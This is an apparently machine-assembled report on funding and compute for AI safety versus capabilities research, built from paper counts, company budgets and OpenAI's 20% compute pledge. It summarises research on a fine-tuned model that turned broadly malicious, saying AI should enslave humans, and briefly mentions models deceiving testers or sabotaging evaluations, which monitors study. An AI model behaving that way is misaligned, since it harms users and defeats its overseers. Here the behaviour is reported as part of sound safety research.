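# Funding for AI safety research and for AI capabilities research: public money, university computing and open models

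## What safety research, capabilities research and compute are

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, or to measure and reduce the harm they can do. AI capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Both need the same kinds of people and the same computer chips, and they often study the same systems, but capabilities research gets far more money. Companies, philanthropies, governments and universities all fund both.

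Definitions of AI safety research differ somewhat in scope. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 scientists and officials, covers only technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This includes methods for assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, and monitoring systems and intervening after release. Governments often speak instead of trustworthy AI, a broad aim that includes fairness and transparency as well as safety and reliability. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University also uses a broad definition, counting research that deals directly with getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That includes studies of bias or explainability, but ordinarily not general gains in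 accuracy or efficiency, even if the more accurate system is also safer.

### How developers make a model, and who can use it

Most of the research discussed here concerns general-purpose models, especially large language models, which produce text and computer code. Such a model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit acts on the next. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It shows the model examples, compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

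The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge by feeding it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model a little further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering politely or reading medical scans. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning an existing one can be cheap enough for a small university group. Much safety research consists of fine-tuning an existing model and observing what changes.

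What outsiders can do with a model depends on how much of it the developer releases. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers inside it, private. Users reach the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers alter the model without seeing its weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back afterwards. Many people call these models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most come without the training code or data, and some have restrictive licences.

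A fully open model comes with its training data, code and records as well. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss model family, lists what this requires in practice: the weights, saved copies from the separate fine-tuning stages, the software for training and testing, and every dataset used, with its licence. A scientist who has only an open-weight model's weights can study what the model does and look inside it, but can't trace a behaviour back to the documents that caused it. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on French-English models, studied whether tampering with training data can be detected, starting at the pre-training stage, which required its team to train several models of their own.

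### A project of each kind

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clear example of capabilities research. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a standard model relates every token to all the earlier ones. The computation therefore grows with the square of the text's length, and very long documents require a great deal of it. DeepSeek's new design reduces this work in two ways. One part merges the stored records of neighbouring tokens and consults only a selection of the merged records. Another part merges them much more heavily and consults all of them. With a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor needed, and a tenth of the memory for stored records. DeepSeek released the weights. The new design improves what the model can do and reduces the computing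 it needs, and under ETO's definition it would not count as safety research.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is an example of safety research. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every sample answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote bad code, as expected, but its behavior also changed unexpectedly in ways unrelated to code. It gave malicious answers to a set of harmless questions 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

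Betley and colleagues then looked for the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a security class. The cause therefore seems to be less the code than the intention that the examples imply, though the researchers offer this as a hypothesis and have not established the mechanism. They also warn that their test questions may not predict harm in real use. The work did not improve any product, but developers fine-tune models on narrow tasks all the time, and they learned of a way for that to go wrong.

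The size of the model mattered too. The effect was nearly absent in the weaker OpenAI models that Betley and colleagues tried, but reached about 50% in the stronger GPT-4.1. Other groups, using different training examples, have since found it in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Safety researchers therefore have to check case by case whether they can learn what they need from small models.

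Some research is both safety research and capabilities research. In 2022 the standard way to build a language model was to train it to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as training it to do what a user asks. OpenAI's alignment team set out to close that gap in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the first model further, using the second model's scores as a reward.

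On the safety side, the resulting models made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where answers should have drawn only on the supplied text. They also produced somewhat less toxic language when asked to be respectful, but bias did not improve. On the capabilities side, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. The method has since become standard, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it is commercially valuable because it makes models helpful and curbs insults and the like, which a company would want even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk.

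Research of this sort is dual-use in the sense that it makes AI both safer and more capable, so it doesn't fit cleanly into either budget line. (In other fields the term usually means technology with civilian and military uses.) *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect a lot of it. People like clever assistants, so a model trained to please them will tend to look more capable as well as better behaved. Ren and colleagues would count work as safety research only if its goal can be measured separately from general ability. Under that strict rule, the preference result of Ouyang and colleagues would be closer to capabilities research. ETO's definition, which includes work on aligning AI with human intentions, would probably include the whole paper. Anyone counting safety research has to decide first how to classify such cases.

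### What a research budget buys

An AI research budget goes mainly to people, data, access to models and compute. Data may be free to download, or it may require paying people to write and rank answers, as OpenAI did. Access to a closed model usually means a fee per request. *OpenMHC* (2026), a project on health data from wearable devices, ran one set of tests through Google's API. The list price was about $3,400, but a courtesy allocation for research reduced the bill to zero. That arrangement depends on the goodwill of the company whose model is being tested.

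Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models; people also use the word for the chips themselves. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and research computing is usually allocated in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, reports on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The project had 1,024 chips available for about 56 days, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour. A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so *Search From the Start* (2026), a much smaller study, lists its hours on two generations of Nvidia chips separately.

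A FLOP, one arithmetic operation, avoids that problem because it measures the work itself and not the time. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) Laws use the total number of FLOP spent on training a model as a rough measure of its power. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money with a formula that amounts to this:

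GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600)

Cost = GPU-hours × price of a GPU-hour

The share of their peak speed that chips reach matters a good deal, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the first version of the Swiss model at 70 billion parameters took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours. That is roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, about a third of the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for chips of that generation. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $12 million, but the true figure is higher because the 6 million hours leave out failures and downtime.

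Compute has become a large part of research budgets partly because developers train bigger models on more data, and partly because newer models do more calculation before they answer. Developers also use compute for much more than the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, found that this run accounts for a minority of research computing at the three companies they could examine. The rest goes to trial runs of various sizes, generating artificial training data, and models that are never released. Smaller projects also need compute for unpublished work. *OpenMHC* used up to 1,400 GPU-hours for its reported results and another 2,200 for experiments left out of the paper, so a grant covering only the published experiments would have paid for less than half of the project's computing.

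Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spend more on compute than on staff and everything else combined. The compute figure includes the cost of serving customers, which is not research. A university group with a few thousand GPU-hours will spend far more on salaries than on compute.

### Who pays

AI companies want models that sell, and safety work that keeps those models dependable and the company out of trouble. Philanthropies want to reduce dangers that they think markets and governments neglect. Governments want economic gains from AI, security, and enough public trust for people to adopt it. Universities want to train students and produce knowledge that others can check and publish on, though grants from companies, philanthropies and governments fund much of their spending.

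These payers often support the same project. Betley and colleagues, who ran the insecure-code experiment, worked at non-profit organisations, several universities and the British government's AI Security Institute. They acknowledge support for two of them from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and computing credits from OpenAI. They also used open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, because they needed the weights to follow the change step by step during training.

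OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) puts the Alignment Project, a British government programme for safety research, at £15 million. These figures give a fair first impression of the difference in scale, but the ratio between them means little, because OpenAI's figure covers all its computing, including the cost of answering users, while the other covers one programme in one country.

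The rest of this report covers three questions. How are money, people and compute divided between safety and capabilities research? Should the public pay for more safety research, given that its results may also benefit people who paid nothing for them? How freely should researchers be able to work on open models that are less capable than frontier models, the most capable models at the time?

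## Counting papers and people: safety research as a share of AI research

Researchers who want to know how much AI research concerns safety usually count papers, because most budgets aren't public. They have to decide which papers to collect and what counts as safety research, then apply that definition to more papers than people could read.

### The whole literature, up to 2023

ETO made the widest count. Staff at Georgetown first labelled a sample of research articles as safety research or not, revising their definition as they went. ETO then wrote simple labelling rules, many based on keywords, and kept those whose labels were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to roughly label a larger training set, trained a classifier on that set to identify safety research, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

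ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. The previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022, also 2%. The yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over each period, but the rest of AI research also grew. The two periods overlap by five years, so a late rise in the share would barely show.

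ETO calls these figures estimates and says that the classifier sometimes labels unrelated articles as safety research. The count also leaves out articles published only in Chinese and research that companies don't publish. The definition is broad, but it excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and tends to exclude public policy. The larger problem today is that the data stop at the end of 2023, and the field has changed a great deal since then.

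### Papers at the leading conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at yearly conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted since 2019 at three of the largest, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class is fairly narrow, covering frontier models and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

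| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. But the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS probably won't change the 2026 share much.

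The language model also assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers. Alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as intended, has 457. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) has 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 286. These four subjects make up almost three quarters of the total. Only 55 papers test for dangerous capabilities, 34 deal with scheming and deception, and 3 deal with biological risk. Some of these gaps may reflect where people publish, because the count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears.

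A second pass searched the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and the language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one, or about 16%. The post estimates that the search missed around 10% of affiliations, which would hardly change the result. Most of the recent growth has come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, so adding up those organisations' budgets would miss the cost of most of this published work.

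In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted 69,290 papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the 0.7% and 6.1% in the LessWrong post. This agreement is limited confirmation because both counts used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes, and well over half of the papers counted in *Whose Safety?* come from the three conferences that the post covered.

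Silva and Oduro tested the sorting by having a Google model, Gemma, repeat the first stage on a sample of 400 papers. With the sample weighted to match the whole collection, Gemma and the DeepSeek model agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in either the safety or the ethics class. They disagreed on 30 papers in the sample, and a human reader sided with Gemma on 18 of them, all papers that the DeepSeek model had wrongly kept. Silva and Oduro had expected such errors and added a stricter second stage, which removed almost a third of the safety candidates.

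### Why the shares differ

ETO's share is 2% and the conference count's is 8.3%, even though ETO uses the broader definition, largely because the two figures cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, the conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, or just under 1%, were safety papers. ETO's share for nearly the same period is about twice that, consistent with its broader definition. The conference share rose steeply after 2023.

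The two counts also cover very different collections. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, ETO's collection has around two million AI articles for those six years, about a hundred times as many as the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023. Safety research may not have grown as fast in the wider literature as it has at a few selective venues.

Silva and Oduro also measured how much the definition of safety matters by comparing their results with an earlier count. For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched for papers containing any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They included robustness, uncertainty and the formal verification of AI systems in safety. Of the papers they classed as safety, 1,882 were also in Silva and Oduro's collection. Silva and Oduro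 classed only 27% of these as safety. They classed 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

Those percentages make it possible to work through an example. Take 1,000 AI papers and suppose that a broad definition picks out 100 of them as safety research. If the same proportions hold, and none of the other 900 papers meets the narrow definition, the possible shares look like this:

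| What counts | Safety papers | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad definition | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Narrow definition plus reliability | 58 | 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Narrow definition | 27 | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| Narrow definition, generative AI papers only | 27 | 400 | 6.8% |

The last row shows what the share would be if 400 of the papers were about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and all 27 safety papers were among them. The share is much larger only because the total is smaller.

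Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a smaller total of this kind. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them, about 12%, as safety and reliability research. Their definition is also broad and includes studies of products already in use. The conference count was below 2% for most of that period, but the two figures don't contradict each other.

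There is also a dispute about what safety should mean. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition because AI companies use it in their own safety policies, but they criticise it for leaving out harms that people already suffer. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in their count mention race in the title or abstract. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the sorting rules put most research on social bias in the ethics class. ETO would count much of that research as safety. A government that promised a tenth of its AI research budget to safety could therefore fund very different research depending on which definition it wrote into law.

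### How many people work on safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the best available estimate of the number of people working on AI safety: about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research worldwide, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The estimate dates from September 2025, so the numbers have probably grown.

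McAleese used an AI research tool to find safety organisations and then looked at each one's website, staff list, LinkedIn pages and publications. McAleese calls the figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess based on this information". The technical list has 67 active organisations. An earlier version of the post prints the whole list, and the largest entry there is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. The AI companies' entries are rougher because outsiders can't easily see which employees work on safety. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's team had over 40 people, not 30.

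The list both overcounts and undercounts. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on the relevant questions. A technical safety researcher at a university objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, missing many others who do the same work elsewhere. McAleese agreed. Another reader noticed that the new edition had raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this that the true current number might be 50–100% higher.

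The paper counts suggest that the undercount is the bigger problem. About 84% of the 2026 conference safety papers had no visible tie to a tracked safety organisation or funder, and many of their authors would be missing from a list like McAleese's. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 20,690 authors. It includes ethics papers, and most of its authors presumably spend only part of their time on safety or ethics, but the number gives an idea of how many researchers contribute without belonging to a safety organisation.

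McAleese's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is also doubtful. The calculation assumes that every organisation had as many staff when it was founded as in 2025, which makes the early figures too high and the growth rate too low. McAleese has accepted, for instance, that the estimate of about 50 people for 2015 is too high.

The headcount also does not give a share, because McAleese did not count capabilities researchers. A fair comparison would need a worldwide estimate of them, using the same rules about part-time work and about who qualifies.

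### Research that serves both aims

All the paper counts put each paper in a single class, although dual-use research can belong to both safety and capabilities. Training with human feedback is the best-known example, since OpenAI's 2022 work made GPT-3 both less prone to invent facts and more useful to customers. Much research of this kind would fall under alignment training, the second-largest subject in the LessWrong count. Moving all 457 of those papers to capabilities would lower safety's share for 2019–2026 from 4.2% to 3.4%, a small change compared with the effect of choosing a broad or narrow definition of safety research.

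Ren and colleagues tried to settle such cases by measurement. They asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to show that a model has become safer, mostly measure how capable a model is. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
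2. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of test scores along which the models differ most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so they used it as a single capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical, around zero if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

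For comparison, the ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models follow. In each, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
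| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Deciding without regard to race, age or gender | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

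Around half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to capabilities. The two preference benchmarks bear directly on human-feedback training, because they test for what that training rewards. A company can improve its score on them by building a larger model, with no new safety work. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety. They warn that researchers also have a reason to do this in grant applications when a funder wants safety projects.

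Sometimes the problem lies in how researchers calculate the score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says that it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If C is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the average Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − C)² + average of p(1 − p)

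The first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second part shrinks towards zero as the model gets more answers right, regardless of how well it judges its own limits. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. A measure built from the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1%, so a funder interested in calibration should ask for that measure.

These figures don't mean that half of safety research is capabilities research, because the correlations compare different models. A researcher can also keep one model fixed and test whether a new method improves its calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for that, but they doubt that researchers will keep to this practice once a benchmark becomes popular. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

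General ability predicts a model's score on the biological weapons test about as well as it predicts its score on TruthfulQA, but in the opposite direction. More capable models score worse because they know more that could help an attacker. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Safety tests measure how much harm a system could do, so GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2, which could not have helped anyone design a weapon. Problems of this kind get worse as models improve, so they need research of their own.

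Some evidence suggests that such research can work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), concludes that progress in capability is only partly correlated with progress in safety. Fine-tuning for safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than expected from general improvements alone.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied a similar test to four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe. The main score, which combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right, had a 76% correlation with scores on a general knowledge exam. The share of harmless records that the model correctly passed had a correlation of only 16%. By the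 standard of Ren and colleagues, R-Judge would be mostly a capabilities test under the main score and clearly distinct from capabilities under the second. Another weakness of the main score is that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 real models.

Wang and colleagues also found that such correlations are unstable in small samples. The correlation for harmless records was 85% with their first nine models and fell to 16% only when they had twenty. The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues used are also a small sample, and several come from the same families, so the exact figures in the table deserve some caution, though the very high and very low ones are probably reliable enough. A correlation with capabilities is a good reason to ask a grant applicant what a better score would prove, but it seems too crude to be the only basis for assigning a project to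 a budget.

### From papers to money

Counting papers gives each one the same weight, whatever it cost. Fine-tuning a small model may need a few hundred GPU-hours, while the Olmo 3 project had about 1.4 million available. Suppose 8 of 100 papers concern safety and cost $100,000 each, while the other 92 cost $1 million each. Safety then has 8% of the papers but less than 1% of the money. These costs are invented, and some safety projects are expensive, but the example shows how much the two shares can differ.

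Paper counts also leave out companies' unpublished work. This includes safety work, such as testing a model before release, but also trial runs and unreleased models, which use a large part of the research computing at the companies Epoch AI examined. Safety's share of the money is therefore probably lower than its share of conference papers.

The paper counts are more useful for seeing which way researchers are moving. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% in seven years is too large to be explained by sorting errors, and it means that many more people now choose to work on safety and get their results past reviewers. It doesn't show that anyone has set aside more money for safety, because a professor with a salary and a general computing grant can switch subjects without asking for a new budget. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, 804 had no visible link to a safety organisation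 or funder, and the count doesn't show who paid for them.

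## How AI companies divide their own research budgets

Leading AI companies do most of the unpublished AI research, and their financial accounts are the best evidence of what it costs. The accounts show large and fast-growing research budgets, but figures for the share spent on safety are rare. Outsiders have mostly had to infer that share from staff lists, publications and occasional company promises.

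### What companies spend on research

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of three developers, in millions of dollars:

| Spending | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
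| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are rougher because Epoch AI estimated them from press reports. A projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion implies costs of $9.7 billion. A gross margin of 40% implies that computing for customers took the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The reports put training at $4.1 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

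Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies, and Z.ai spent almost seven times its revenue on it. These figures combine safety and capabilities research.

Anthropic's budget has grown a lot since then. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion for the first half of the year, which puts costs at about $17.0 billion. If research compute took the same 42% of costs as in 2025, it came to about $7 billion in those six months. Researchers' pay and other research expenses could bring the whole research budget to roughly $10 billion, but that is only a guess based on the 2025 proportions.

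Anthropic's operating expenses rose again in the third quarter, to $17.5 billion from $10.6 billion in the second, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company spent more in those three months than in the whole first half of the year. Compute and infrastructure accounted for nearly $10 billion of the third-quarter total, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this went on serving customers, so the whole amount should not be counted as research spending.

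### The safety share that Anthropic published

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). No other leading developer seems to have published a comparable figure, and none, including Anthropic, seems to have published safety's share of its spending in dollars. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, its announcement listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of the money, but the order is weak evidence of how much each use will receive.

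Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. For now the 6% is the company's own estimate, though Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures from inside the company. The estimate also covers only one week, so a large training run that week would have lowered safety's share, and a round of tests before a release might have raised it.

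Even so, 6% of such a budget is a lot of money. If research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, as it did in 2025, research compute cost about $6 billion and safety's share was about $360 million. By comparison, Britain's entire Alignment Project has £15 million in funding.

The share of compute may also understate the share of effort. Anthropic itself pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. To get from compute to the whole research budget, one also has to know what the safety researchers cost:

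Safety's share of the budget = (compute's share of the budget × safety's share of compute) + (the rest of the budget × safety's share of the rest)

A company that spends 60% of its research budget on compute, and uses 6% of that compute for safety, spends 3.6% of the budget on safety compute. If safety also gets 5% of the other spending, which is mostly salaries, its overall share is 3.6% + 2% = 5.6%. If it gets 20%, its overall share is 3.6% + 8% = 11.6%. A published compute share of 6% is therefore compatible with overall safety shares that differ by a factor of about two. A company could resolve this ambiguity by also publishing the number of its safety staff.

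### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise to give safety research a fixed share of compute. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to this problem over those four years.

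The last three words limited the promise a good deal, because they fixed the amount of compute while the company kept growing. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending has risen about threefold a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and promised 20 of them, at that rate it would have 2,700 units in 2026, and all 20 promised units together would be 0.7% of that year's supply. The announcement also left open whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end.

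Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The report cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. OpenAI broke up the team and said it was integrating the members into its other research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

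That summer several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company answered that it was still committed to at least 20% over several years, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. OpenAI said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this reading some support. But it also described the purpose as aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. On the broader reading, OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway, such as blocking abusive requests to ChatGPT.

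Neither answer included a figure for the compute that safety teams had used. The reports of a shortfall rely on former employees and unnamed sources, but the reports agree with one another, and OpenAI's reply disputed what the promise covered more than how much the team had received. Outsiders could check such a pledge only if it specified the total, the period and the kinds of work that count.

### Counting safety staff

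In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated the companies' staffing and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson compared the investment in their jobs to a rounding error beside the money for making the systems more powerful.

The cost of safety staff across AI companies can be estimated very roughly from Anthropic's personnel costs, which have passed $100,000 per employee per month, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is at least $1.2 million per employee a year, and at that rate 400 safety staff would cost $480 million a year. If Anthropic alone spent $10 billion on research in the first half of 2026, its research budget for those six months was about 20 times as large. The estimate assumes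 that safety staff at every company earn as much as the average Anthropic employee, and it leaves out the compute they use, which may well cost as much again.

Headcounts have the same weakness as McAleese's list of safety organisations, where readers disagreed about who belonged. Someone who trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons may work on a product team and have no safety title, and members of a safety team may spend half their week improving the product.

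### Counting what companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to see how the safety share changed over time.

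Safety's share rose at OpenAI and, by a smaller amount, at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, which surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke suggests that the amount of safety work may have stayed the same while the product teams began to publish more.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. Anthropic averages about 17 posts a year. With that many posts and a true share of half, chance alone would give a 90% range of about 20 points either way in any one year. Fitting a curve to all the years together helps somewhat, but the three companies' uncertainty ranges still overlap or nearly do.

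A more serious problem, found by readers of the version that Finke posted on LessWrong, is that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety results. This omission may explain part of the apparent decline, and Finke agreed to add the blog in a second version. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller than it would among language-model papers alone.

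Another reader objected that leading companies seldom publish research that improves their best models. They have less reason to hide safety results, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. The reader thought that public data could not answer the question at all, which seems right for the share of spending. A fall in publications could still be a useful warning if it lasted several years and the count included every company blog.

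### Which safety work pays for itself

Companies have commercial reasons to fund some kinds of safety research. Business customers won't trust a model that makes up facts with their accounts or medical records, so work on reliability brings in revenue. Filters against fraud and abuse protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* reported that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win over large businesses. Anthropic told investors in 2025 that its alignment and interpretability research underpins the performance and reliability of its models.

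Other work brings in little or no money. Research on whether a future model might deceive the people testing it does not make today's model easier to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can delay a launch, and a bad result may stop it. If the research succeeds and the company publishes it, rivals and the public get much of the benefit without paying for it. From outside, this work can look like work that sells. A monitor that catches a model sabotaging its own evaluation uses similar methods to one that catches credit-card fraud, but only the fraud monitor has customers waiting for it.

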